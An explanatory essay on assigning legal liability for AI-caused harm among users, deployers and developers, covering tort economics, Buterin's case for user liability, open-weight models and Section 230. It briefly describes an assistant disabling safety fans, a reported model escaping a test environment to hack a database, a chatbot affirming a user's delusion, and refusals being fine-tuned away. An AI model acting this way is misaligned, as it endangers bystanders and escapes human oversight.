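# Who should be liable for harm done with AI: users, deployers or developers

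## Who builds, offers and uses AI, and what liability law is for

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system plays a part in the harm, that duty could fall on the person who used the system, the business that offered it, or the company that built the underlying model. Courts in the United States mostly decide who is liable under tort law, the rules about wrongful injuries to people and property. Most tort law is state law, and judges developed much of it case by case. Legislators have begun to pass statutes about AI, but there are still few of them, so existing tort rules apply by default. People who expect to pay for harm will build, sell or use AI differently, so even those with no interest in damages awards argue about who should be liable.

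### From the developer to the injured stranger

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that can write, program and operate other software. A software firm rents access to the model and uses it to build an assistant that runs the machinery in industrial buildings. A cold-storage warehouse subscribes, and its manager tells the assistant to cut the electricity bill. The assistant switches off the refrigeration room's ventilation fans, which draw a lot of power. Ammonia from a small leak, which the fans would have cleared, builds up and explodes. The blast wrecks the bakery next door and injures its staff.

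The company that trained the model is the developer. The software firm is the deployer, meaning a business that offers an AI system to others or builds it into a service. The warehouse is the user, because it decides what the system is for in this case. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, divides the possible defendants in the same way in *d/acc* (2025). But the European Union's AI Act uses "deployer" for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, which here would be the warehouse, and some American writers would call the software firm the "operator".

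The bakery's staff have no role in the chain and never accepted anyone's terms of service. Real cases also involve victims like them. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Ramakrishnan in the Yale Journal on Regulation, discusses a chatbot that endorses a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him. The user then kills her. A complaint filed against OpenAI in December 2025 makes similar allegations.

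One company often holds several roles. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also sells ChatGPT to the public, so it is both developer and deployer. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a user can run it on their own machine with no deployer in between. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that firms frequently adapt general models to particular trades. A firm that retrains a model to do this takes on part of the developer's role. One company can also hold all the roles. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI had built and was running for its own purposes escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked another company's online database, an incident Ramakrishnan cites. There was no customer to share the blame.

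AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a task over many steps, make the user's role less clear in another way. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user has chosen the goal and almost none of the steps. Similarly, the warehouse manager asked for cheaper electricity but chose almost none of the steps that led to the dead fans.

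### What liability is for

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes of tort law: to compensate people for wrongful injuries, to deter harmful conduct, and to punish. Courts punish mostly through punitive damages, a sum above the victim's loss that they award only for especially bad behaviour. The debate about AI liability is largely about compensation and deterrence.

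Compensation is the simpler idea. A person who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a house pays the owner $3,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains that tort differs from criminal law because the injured party, not the state, starts the case and receives the money. But lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. The Harvard economist Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. If the only aim were to get the bakers' hospital bills paid, insurance or a public fund would probably do it more cheaply. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, considers no-fault schemes of this kind, which pay quickly without anyone having to establish blame, for harm by AI agents.

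Much of the case for suing somebody in the AI chain must rest on deterrence. A party that expects to pay for harm will spend money to prevent it. Regulation can also prevent harm, but it sets requirements in advance. A regulator might require the deployer to test its assistant before selling it, and could fine the firm for skipping the test even if no harm occurred. Under liability, the deployer chooses its own precautions, knowing it may have to pay for any harm that follows.

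*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) sets out four considerations for deciding whether liability or regulation suits a given risk. The first is knowledge. If the deployer understands its product better than any agency does, it makes sense to let the deployer choose the precautions and hold it liable for the results. The second and third favour regulation, because the injurer may be unable to pay in full and victims may never sue. A victim who has lost $100 will not spend $200 on a lawsuit, even if the prospect of that lawsuit would have led the injurer to spend $1 on care and avoid nearly all the harm. The fourth is administrative cost. The paper concludes that liability should mainly handle ordinary torts, while serious hazards to health and the environment need direct rules as well. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*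 (Shavell, 1984), finds that neither tool is better in general and that using both is usually better than using either alone. Advanced AI seems to fit these categories awkwardly, because the companies know far more than the regulators but some of the possible harms are enormous.

### The kinds of liability

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. For example, a driver who hits someone while looking at a phone is negligent. The victim has to show that the driver owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury of a kind the law recognises. Physical injury and property damage count, but courts are much warier of claims for lost money alone.

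Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the breach was its proximate cause, meaning the link between them is direct enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible. This usually depends on whether the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury. If the distracted driver breaks a pedestrian's leg, the link is plain. If the driver hits a power pole, and hours later someone across town falls on a staircase left dark by the outage, a court may well find the connection too remote. Proximate cause matters a great deal for AI developers because other people's decisions often come between their work and the harm.

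Under strict liability, the injurer pays no matter how careful they were. American courts reserve it mainly for unusually dangerous activities, the standard example being blasting with explosives.

Product liability covers harm from defective products. If a water heater bursts and floods a house, the owner can recover from a commercial seller by proving that the heater was defective when sold and that the defect caused the damage, without having to prove carelessness. In the nineteenth century, injured people generally needed a contract with whoever they sued, which could prevent them from suing the manufacturer, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication. That changed in the early twentieth century with *MacPherson v. Buick*, in which a motorist successfully sued the carmaker although he had bought the car from a dealer. The present argument over AI developers is somewhat similar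 because it also involves a remote maker, an intermediary who sold the product, and a victim who wants to sue the maker.

Joint and several liability applies when more than one party is liable for the same harm. The victim may collect the whole sum from any of them, and the defendants then divide the cost among themselves. If two careless drivers collide and cause a pedestrian $100,000 in harm, and one driver has no money, the pedestrian can collect all $100,000 from the other. Many American states have limited this rule, so that in some cases a defendant owes only its own share.

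Ramakrishnan reads current law to mean that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Product liability might apply too, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. The bakery's lawyers would therefore plead negligence against everyone in the chain and add a product liability claim, hoping the court allows it.

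### A precaution that pays for itself

Suppose the deployer could have spent $20,000 on a lock that stops the assistant from switching off safety equipment unless a person approves. The lock would cut the chance of an explosion that does $10 million of harm from 1% to 0.2%. The expected harm (probability times loss) would fall from $100,000 to $20,000, so the deployer would prevent $80,000 of expected harm by spending $20,000.

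In Shavell's notation, care is worth taking when

x < (p − p′)h

where x is the cost of care, p and p′ are the chances of harm without and with it, and h is the size of the harm. The idea is older than the notation. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand reasoned in much the same way about a barge accident: someone is negligent who omits a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would avoid.

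A solvent deployer that is liable will buy the lock under either of the main rules. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $100,000 without the lock and $40,000 with it ($20,000 for the lock and $20,000 for the remaining risk). Under negligence, a court would find the firm careless for omitting so cheap a safeguard, so the firm expects to pay $100,000 without the lock and only the lock's $20,000 price with it. Solvency matters because a firm that could never pay $10 million has less reason to fear owing it.

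Under strict liability the deployer bears the $20,000 of risk that the lock does not remove, while under negligence the bakery bears it. This difference affects how much of the activity takes place. If serving the warehouse earns the deployer $30,000 before it pays for the lock, then under negligence it makes $10,000 and takes the customer. Under strict liability it would expect to lose $10,000, so it would raise its price or decline. Shavell shows more generally that negligence leads injurers to take the right care but to do too much of the risky activity.

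That result depends on the injurer's earnings reflecting the whole benefit of the activity, which is doubtful for AI. If the assistant also saves $25,000 for people who never pay the deployer, the service is worth having, but strict liability could still lead the deployer to withdraw it. Ramakrishnan gives such benefits as a main reason to prefer negligence for developers. This is a serious point, though nobody has good figures for how large the uncounted benefits are or how they compare with the uncounted harms.

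### The cheapest avoider, and what contracts can change

The example assumed that the deployer would pay. Guido Calabresi, one of the founders of the economic study of law, proposed putting liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, explain that he meant this test to replace the inquiry into fault. A court would ask only who was best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result, not whether the accident should have been avoided. Manufacturers could then spread the cost through their prices, so that buyers in effect paid for insurance.

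In the warehouse case the deployer looks like the cheapest avoider, because it knows that its assistant controls industrial machinery and it needs to add only one lock. The warehouse could hire a night engineer to watch the assistant, but that would cost several times as much, and the developer would have to anticipate every safety device in every industry its customers serve. Other harms have different cheapest avoiders. If a stranger asks a general chatbot how to culture a dangerous virus, the developer can train the model once to refuse, so that thousands of deployers need not each build their own filter. If a user sets out to commit fraud, the cheapest precaution is for the user not to do it. People who disagree about AI liability can therefore all appeal to Calabresi's principle, and much of their disagreement is about the facts they apply it to.

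Shavell points out that the idea of a single cheapest avoider assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. Often the best outcome requires some care from both, and that looks like the normal case in AI.

A mistaken choice about who is liable does less damage if the parties can bargain around it. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, gives the example of a cattle-raiser whose animals trample a neighbour's crops. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he must pay that $3 in damages. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without the steer, and he loses that money by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it brings in more than $3. Provided that bargaining costs nothing, the legal rule affects who ends up richer but not the size of the herd.

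Developers and deployers already have contracts with each other, so they can sometimes agree on who takes precautions and who pays for harm. Suppose a court would hold the developer liable for the explosion even though the deployer can fit the lock more cheaply. The developer can make the lock a condition of the licence, or require the deployer to reimburse it for any damages. Users are a harder case because, although a large company can negotiate, an individual clicks "accept" on standard terms and probably has no idea of the risk.

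Bargaining fails completely in the bakery case because nobody could have identified the staff beforehand as the people to negotiate with. *The Basic Economics of Tort Liability* observes that many injuries have no connection to any transaction, and the market gives no protection against these. A customer who knows that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer, but a bystander has no such influence. The law of negligence partly fills this gap. As a Lawfare article on frontier AI developers explains, a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. The firms in the chain can agree among themselves who bears the cost, but their agreement cannot remove the bakery staff's claim.

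### Why a decentralist cares who pays

Buterin approaches liability differently, through his programme d/acc, which stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technology, but favouring technology that protects people over technology that helps attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include air filtering, early detection of epidemics and more secure software.

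Who is liable matters to someone with these aims, because liability gives the liable party a reason to control other people. A developer that is liable for everything its customers do has a reason to identify them, monitor what they type, turn some of them away and keep its models closed. *d/acc* therefore favours placing liability as close to the end user as possible.

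## The decentralist case for making users liable

Buterin first set out d/acc in a 2023 essay. The reply he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that the world could build all of his protective technologies if it had 50 years, but that AI as capable as people might be three years away, and superintelligence another three years after that. On that schedule, somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down, through regulation that powerful people will dislike. Buterin conceded that he had offered little here beyond vague appeals not to build risky kinds of superintelligence. In *d/acc*, published in January 2025, he therefore asked what regulation he would support if the risk is high and the dangerous systems could arrive within five years.

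He gave two answers, and liability is the milder one. The other, which he would use only if liability seemed too weak, is a way to shut down 90 to 99% of the world's AI computing power for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would stop working unless it received new signatures every week from three international bodies, and nobody could authorise one machine without authorising them all. His case for user liability takes up only a few paragraphs, and it makes most sense as the milder part of an emergency plan rather than as a complete theory of tort law.

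### A rule that does not depend on this year's technology

Buterin's general complaint about regulation is that it "overfits". In statistics, a model overfits if it matches past data so closely that it predicts new data badly. California's SB 1047 bill, for example, proposed regulating only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model near the state of the art for about $6 million, and newer models such as OpenAI's o1 moved much of the expense from training a model to running it. A threshold based on training cost works badly in both cases.

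Liability depends on the harm. If a warehouse's AI assistant blows up a bakery, the bakers have the same claim whether the model cost $6 million or $600 million, and whatever technique its developer used. Buterin adds that libertarian-leaning economists often support liability for this reason.

This is a good argument for preferring liability to technical rules, but not for holding users liable rather than developers. Developer liability would not depend on training costs either. Liability can also lag behind the technology, because under negligence courts have to work out what reasonable care means for each new kind of system, and they do so slowly.

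### Why the user

Buterin writes that "putting liability on users feels most incentive-compatible." An arrangement is incentive-compatible when people who follow their own interests end up doing what its designer wanted. His main reason is that the user decides exactly how the AI is used, while the link between how a company develops a model and what people later do with it is often unclear. A company training a general model cannot know whether a given customer will use it to write a cookbook or a thousand fraudulent emails, but the customer does.

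This is about right for a chatbot that drafts text, but "exactly" is too strong for agents, because the warehouse manager, like Kolt's imaginary investor, chose little more than the goal.

A rule that makes whoever directs the system liable would apply to a laboratory's internal experiments as well as to members of the public. When OpenAI's model escaped in July 2026, the company had no customer to blame. OpenAI was the user because it had decided what the model was running for.

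Buterin also partly answers the problem of agents by arguing that user liability should make people want fewer of them. He hopes it will push companies away from self-sustaining artificial life and towards "mecha suits for the human mind", a reference to the robotic suits in Japanese science fiction that a pilot wears and steers. A tool that its user keeps directing is less likely to do something the user never wanted.

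Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the warehouse can choose between two assistants. One acts alone and saves $60,000 a year on electricity. The other asks the manager before it touches safety equipment, and it saves only $40,000 because somebody has to answer its questions. As in the earlier example, an explosion does $10 million of harm. The chance of an explosion each year is 1% with the first assistant and 0.2% with the second.

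If the warehouse is not liable, it chooses the assistant that acts alone and is $20,000 better off. If the warehouse is liable, that assistant costs it $40,000 a year on average ($60,000 saved, less $100,000 of expected damages), while the assistant that asks still earns it $20,000. With enough customers like this, developers would have good reason to build assistants that ask.

The calculation works only if the manager knows the two probabilities. A manager who believes both products are equally safe will buy the one that acts alone under either liability rule. Shavell's first consideration in choosing between liability and regulation was knowledge, and users generally know less than anyone else in the chain about how a model behaves in unusual conditions. Users' ignorance may not last, since the seller of the safer assistant has a reason to publish evidence. But their ignorance weakens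 the argument most for new systems, which are the ones that worried Buterin's critics.

The argument also depends on the premise that tools under close human direction are better than autonomous systems. User liability discourages autonomous agents, which is a drawback for anyone who expects great benefits from them. Buterin has continued to prefer closely directed tools. In February 2026 he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs, as quoted in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. A month later, in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) argued that AI should be a bicycle for the mind and criticised the ambition to automate everything as fast as possible.

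### Liability as a cause of surveillance

Buterin's remaining reason, and the one most particular to a decentralist, is that liability pushes developers to control their customers. Besides closed models and surveillance, he lists "KYC" ("know your customer", the identity checks that banks carry out), the locking out of large regions of the world, and collusion between states and businesses to restrict users in secret. He compares the collusion to debanking, in which banks refuse to give people accounts.

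Liability could give a developer reasons to restrict access to its model and monitor its users. The developer cannot supervise a copy of the model on a stranger's computer, and it needs its customers' names if it wants to pass claims on to them. Records of what they type could help it show a court that it was careful. It may also decide not to serve a country with few paying customers and unfamiliar courts. Buterin offers no data on how often liability has these effects.

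He gives these effects so much weight because he thinks danger often comes from the centre. His main example is Covid. Research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic, he writes, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. If a few companies and agencies decided who could use powerful AI, outsiders would find their mistakes similarly hard to correct.

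User liability also depends on knowing who the users are, a difficulty Buterin does not work through. The bakery can sue the warehouse next door, but nobody can serve court papers on an anonymous account. A legislature that relied on user liability would probably come under pressure to make AI companies record their customers' identities, so that victims had someone to sue. That requirement would bring back the identity checks.

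### A deposit instead of a name

A year later, *ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Buterin, proposed a system that bears on this difficulty, although it addresses payment and misuse, not lawsuits. People who pay an AI company by card link every question they ask to their real name. The paper proposes that users instead put down a deposit and then send requests anonymously. They would do this with zero-knowledge ("ZK") proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing anything else. The user proves that one of the depositors has enough money left to pay for a request, without showing which one.

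Each request uses up a numbered ticket, and the proof has to establish that

(i + 1) · C_max ≤ D + R

where i is the ticket's number, counting from zero, C_max is the most a request can cost, D is the deposit and R is the total of refunds so far. With a deposit of $100 and a maximum price of $1, a user can send 100 requests. If each turns out to cost 20 cents, the refunds come to $80 and pay for at least 80 more.

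A cheat would try to spend one ticket twice. To prevent this, every request discloses one point on a straight line,

y = k + a · x

where k is the user's secret key, x depends on the message, and the slope a changes with each ticket. A single point fits any number of lines, so it gives nothing away about k. Two different messages on the same ticket produce two points on the same line, and anyone who sees both can calculate the key and take the deposit.

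That deals with unpaid bills. For abuse, such as asking for instructions to build a weapon, the user puts down a second deposit, which the AI company can destroy but cannot keep, so it doesn't profit directly from a false accusation. A public record shows each deposit the company destroys, which lets outsiders check how often this happens while the user stays anonymous. EtherWorld's *Vitalik’s ZK API Proposal Aims to Make Ethereum the Home for AI* quotes "Replace identity with stake" as Crapis's slogan for the idea.

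As a substitute for user liability, the scheme provides some deterrence but no compensation. If the warehouse had lost a deposit, the bakers would have received none of it. The deposit is also fixed in advance, and few users could lock up anything close to $10 million. The AI company would no longer need to know who its customers are, but it, rather than a court, would still decide which requests count as abuse.

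Some people who replied to Crapis and Buterin doubted even that users would stay anonymous. An engineer who had worked on serving models explained that a company could use response times and answer lengths to work out which requests came from the same person. Another reader thought that a long-term user's prompts would identify them, and that society would insist on identity checks whatever the cryptography allowed.

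### Why he does not stop at users

People sometimes cite Buterin as if he wanted only users to pay. His actual position is more moderate. He acknowledges what he calls a classic argument against making users solely liable: they may be ordinary people without much money, or anonymous, so that nobody could pay for a catastrophe. He thinks critics can overstate this, since the average customer of an AI company is large enough to sue, but he accepts that the argument is valid and needs an answer. His answer is that someone in the chain with the resources to take proper care must have a reason to take it. Deployers and developers are both available, and both have a lot of influence over how safe a model is. (In passing he suggests a further target, the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks.)

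He ranks the defendants but excludes none of them. He writes that user liability "feels most incentive-compatible" and that deployer liability "seems reasonable", and he accepts developer liability on similar terms, under a general principle about control. He leaves out much that a legislator would need, including whether to apply negligence or strict liability, how the three should divide the damages, and whether a victim must seek compensation from the user first.

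### The tax on control

Under Buterin's principle, the law may put a "tax" on control. People can build things whether or not they keep control of them, but if they do keep control, "20% of the control has to be used for our purposes", where "our" presumably means the public's. Buterin gives no basis for the 20% figure, which is surely an illustration rather than a rate a court could apply.

This means that a company that can influence what others do with its product must use some, but not necessarily all, of that influence to prevent harm. A developer that had to pay for all harm, however careful it was, would have a reason to use every means of control available to it, whereas one that owes only a limited effort can stop once it has made that effort. Such a limited duty sounds closer to negligence than to strict liability.

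The principle overlaps with Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider, because a party with no control cannot prevent much harm. The two differ when control is expensive to use. The developer of the model behind the warehouse assistant could in theory inspect every command the model sends to every machine, but it would be far from the cheapest avoider.

The first case is a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers. The developer handles every request and can train the model to refuse certain tasks, filter the answers, repair a fault overnight and close an account. It has nearly all the control, so it owes the tax in full. If a stranger asks how to culture a dangerous virus, the developer should have made the model refuse. In the warehouse case its duty might be more general, such as training the model to ask before it switches off any equipment that could be there for safety.

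Buterin fears some of these powers. Checking customers' identities and reading their conversations are surveillance, but a developer can train a model to refuse requests without knowing who the customer is. A tax on control would suit d/acc well if developers could meet it through safer training, but would defeat its purpose if they had to monitor customers. Buterin does not say which uses of control count. A court might also push developers toward monitoring, since the victim's lawyer will ask why a company that could have watched a dangerous customer chose not to.

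The developer of an open-weight model loses most of its control over the model when it publishes it. Before then, it chooses the training data, builds in refusals, runs tests and decides whether to publish at all. Afterwards, it cannot recall the model or find out who has it. On the most natural reading of the principle, the developer is responsible for the choices it made before release, not for what others do with the model later. A business that hosts the published model for others controls that service, so it owes the tax as a deployer. Someone who runs the model at home is a user.

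Buterin thinks this gap is manageable. He expects the most powerful models to be closed, and argues that if they are open instead, deployer liability will not be very useful but will do little harm. That is a fair reply to people who worry that liability will crush open models, but it does little to reassure those who were counting on liability to prevent a disaster.

The open-weight case also shows the principle's weakest point, that a developer can reduce its tax by giving control away. A driver who parks a lorry on a hill with the handbrake off has no control over it while it rolls, but that is no defence, because he had control when he walked away. A developer likewise has complete control over whether to publish a model, and for a dangerous model that may be the decision that matters most. If the tax covers that decision, open developers can owe a great deal. If it doesn't, a company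 could escape liability by releasing a model that would have been safer to keep private.

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that liability should not depend on openness. He traces the idea of an open-source exception to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. Giving something valuable to the public does not excuse the giver from taking due care. Buterin would relieve open developers of liability because they lack control, not because they are generous, so Choi's argument does not answer his. But the two positions are compatible only if "due care" includes care in deciding whether to publish, and a decentralist may not want courts to second-guess that decision.

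The third case is a fine-tuned copy, meaning a version of a published model that somebody else has trained further. Whoever does the extra training controls the copy and becomes a developer of it. If a hobbyist downloads a model that refuses to help with weapons and trains the refusals away, the hobbyist made the change that mattered and should owe most of the tax. Buterin gives the original developer some credit in this case, because he describes the need to fine-tune an open model before it will do something forbidden as a "speed-bump". But if a refrigeration company retrains the same model on its manuals, and the explosion comes from a flaw that was there from the start, more of the responsibility stays with the original developer. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service on its own servers never gives up control.

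The speed bump's value depends on how easily people can get over it. In an online discussion of Buterin's later work, the legal scholar yonathan_arbel pointed out that volunteers deliberately remove the safeguards from many open models. One person can remove them and share the result with everyone else, so that the safeguards slow down only that first person.

### The limits he admits

Liability only works on people whom courts can reach, and Buterin says it does not solve the problem of militaries and other "above-the-law" actors. He thinks militaries are the most likely culprits if superintelligent AI causes a catastrophe, so this is a large exception by his own account. He expects any government that passes safety rules to exempt its own forces and the companies that work closely with them. In March 2026 he argued that safety regulation becomes fragile if it inevitably exempts national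 security organisations, according to BitcoinEthereumNews' *Vitalik calls out double standards in AI safety regulation dilemma* (2026).

Buterin also describes both liability and the hardware pause as "temporary stopgaps". He reasons that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now. His tax on control weakens as the hardware shrinks, because once a dangerous model runs on a laptop, there may be no deployer, the developer may have lost control years earlier, and only the user is left to sue. Liability therefore gives people time to develop secure software, clean indoor air and the rest of d/acc's protective technology. It could also speed up that work, since people who expect to pay for harm have a reason to install defences. He mentions Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising as an example.

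He also warns against putting liability everywhere. He wants to keep the ordinary freedom that lets "the little guy" take part in innovation without fear of lawsuits. This warning is slightly at odds with the rest of his case, because the little guy will often be a user.

### What he has written since

In July 2025 Buterin published a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems that do not share human goals take over the world. He argued that the defenders' position was less hopeless than the scenario implied, and that society should "armor the sheep" more and hunt the wolves less. Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed that making potential victims harder to hurt is preferable where possible, but pointed out that the police hunt murderers because nobody prevents murder by giving everyone body armour. With superintelligence,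 he thought the priority had to be making sure the most powerful systems are trustworthy.

Their disagreement about defences matters for liability because Buterin wants liability to allow more time for those defences. If Kokotajlo is right that a company six months ahead could have an unbeatable lead, a lawsuit would come far too late, and users' fear of damages would not restrain the leading company. Tom Davidson, another participant, was less worried. He argued that large physical changes take years to roll out, so defenders six months behind could still manage.

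Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, raised a more practical doubt in the same discussion. He asked why, if defensive AI naturally keeps ahead of harmful AI, nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of delusions that chatbots have encouraged. A supporter of liability could reply that nobody had to pay for the harm caused by not building it. But user liability would not have helped much, because a deluded person is poorly able to respond to the threat of a lawsuit, and the companies that could have built the safeguard would still have owed nothing.

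Buterin has become more critical of one safeguard, which is to make AI models and DNA-synthesis machines refuse dangerous requests. On 13 March 2026 he distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit to which he had given a very large sum in cryptocurrency in 2021. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* quotes his complaint that the institute relied on this safeguard. He called it "a very fragile solution" because people can trick the models or fine-tune the refusals away, and he feared that its failure would lead to calls to ban open-source AI.

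That complaint makes the tax on control harder to apply. In January 2025 Buterin treated the need for fine-tuning as a small obstacle to misuse, which gave an open developer's precautions some value. By March 2026 he cited fine-tuning as one reason to expect such precautions to fail. If refusals achieve little, a liable developer has to find another use for its 20%, most obviously keeping the weights closed and monitoring customers. Buterin would prefer to put the effort into defences outside the model, but a developer cannot install defences such as air filters in other people's buildings.

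In the same post he praised a declaration that the institute supported, saying it united people around keeping humans in charge. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) includes a clause that makes developers and deployers liable for defects, for misrepresenting what their systems can do and for inadequate safety controls. Another clause bars deployers from using AI as a shield against responsibility for their own actions. The praise that Bitcoinist quotes mentions neither clause, and signatories agree only with the spirit of the principles, so it is weak evidence of his views on liability. It is consistent, though, with his concession in January 2025 that developers and deployers should sometimes pay.

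## The case for shielding developers from what others do with their models

Buterin would still make developers pay for some harm, but other critics of developer liability would protect them from nearly every legal claim over what someone else did with a model. These critics think the law should punish the fraud or the break-in, not the building of models. The libertarian magazine Reason put this view in a headline, *Don't blame AI labs for what hackers do with their tools* (2026), and argued that "a federal power grab" would be the wrong response to a major attack. David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026, once argued that enforcement should focus on people who misuse AI, according to BitDegree, a cryptocurrency education site.

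Decentralists such as Buterin would agree with much of this. Like supporters of a shield, they look first to the user, who chooses what to do with the model, and they fear that a few companies or officials will decide who may use AI. But Buterin wants more time to build defences, and he likes user liability partly because it should make people want fewer autonomous agents. Supporters of a shield mostly want AI to spread faster, and they argue that a shield helps innovation, free use and competition. They also reject his tax on control, so a full shield would let a developer ignore a dangerous customer it could easily have stopped.

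### A tool with countless lawful uses

A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its computer systems or help a thief break into them, and both might type the same request. If the developer must pay for the damage the thief does, it may refuse both or demand to know who is asking. Most of the loss would then fall on lawful users, who far outnumber the criminals. Courts don't make the maker of a spreadsheet program pay when an embezzler uses it to hide stolen money.

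The argument from competition is that lawsuits cost money even when the defendant wins, and that this burden falls hardest on small developers. A $3 million legal defence would take 0.03% of a year's revenue at a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 60% at a start-up with revenue of $5 million. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) summarises a related argument by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, which Weil opposes. Frazier contends that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage, and that it is too early to rely on existing tort law while the norms of AI are still forming. The effect on small firms could be weaker than the example above implies, because victims usually prefer to sue someone who can pay.

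Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) also argues from history, listing technologies that grew up with limited exposure to lawsuits, including Covid vaccines, SpaceX rocket launches, social media and most software. The list is suggestive, but vaccines also needed a regulator's authorisation and rocket companies needed launch licences, so liability was not their only reason to be careful. Cars, by contrast, became a mass industry after *MacPherson v. Buick* let motorists sue the manufacturer. Another passage of the same series, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, concedes that people who want liability to encourage safety "have a point", and asks whether individuals and small businesses should really bear the risk of errors they could not have foreseen.

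The comparison with tools works best for open-weight models. A crowbar's maker can't control how buyers use it, and the developer of a published model is in much the same position. A developer that hosts its model is more like a locksmith. The customer describes the door, and the locksmith does the skilled work and can decline the job. Most people who call a locksmith are locked out of their own homes, but a locksmith who opened any door for anyone would still be careless.

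A developer also doesn't have to foresee each misuse to guard against a whole category of it. Companies train models to refuse help with biological weapons without knowing who will ask. Requests like the hospital's are harder to guard against because the lawful and criminal versions look the same, so the argument for a shield is much stronger in those cases.

### The comparison with Section 230

American law already shields online platforms in this way. Under Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, a platform is generally not liable for what its users post, so the victim of a defamatory comment can sue the commenter but not the website.

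In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. The ruling gave online services a reason not to moderate, which Congress wanted to remove when it passed Section 230. Without a similar shield, AI developers could have a reason not to watch for misuse, since their own records might prove that they knew about a dangerous customer.

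Section 230 protects a platform only from liability for content that somebody else provided, and anyone even partly responsible for creating the content counts as a provider. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) explains why this rule fits AI badly. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a public figure, the user didn't write the accusation, and the model that did is not a legal person. Someone defamed in a website comment can still sue the commenter when the website is shielded, but shielding the chatbot's developer could leave the victim with nobody to sue.

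AI companies have been reluctant to test whether Section 230 protects them. Tran writes that, as of April 2026, no case about AI-generated text had materially raised it. When OpenAI was sued because ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement, it won on ordinary defamation grounds instead. A company that invokes Section 230 risks a ruling that its model's output is not speech, and it could then lose constitutional free-speech protection as well.

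Victims' lawyers have therefore tended to describe chatbots as defective products. The family of a teenager who killed himself after months of chatbot conversations took this approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The judge observed that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." (An LLM is a large language model, the kind behind chatbots.) The court also let claims proceed against Google, which had supplied cloud infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*.

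### The White House framework of March 2026

On 20 March 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for a new shield that would not depend on Section 230. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It says states should not regulate AI development, unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it, or "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The recommendations are nonbinding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

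The same list would let states keep enforcing "laws of general applicability against AI developers and users", including laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers. Negligence law is also generally applicable. If a thief used the flaw-finding model to rob a hospital, the hospital might sue the developer under state negligence law for having no safeguards. The clause on general laws seems to allow that claim, but the clause on third parties may forbid it, depending on whether "penalize" covers damages or only fines. The framework does not define the word, and because most tort law is state law, its meaning could affect many claims against developers.

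The law firm Lowenstein (2026) reads the clause as a liability shield that may still leave developers open to claims over a malfunctioning model. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the potential shield to the statutory defences that protect gun manufacturers. On either reading, the clause would probably not help the developer in the bakery case, because the warehouse manager asked only for a lower electricity bill and broke no obvious law.

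Reason (2026) interpreted the White House AI framework as effectively recognising a "right to compute". But the privacy group EPIC objected in *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026) that the framework put corporate interests ahead of the public's.

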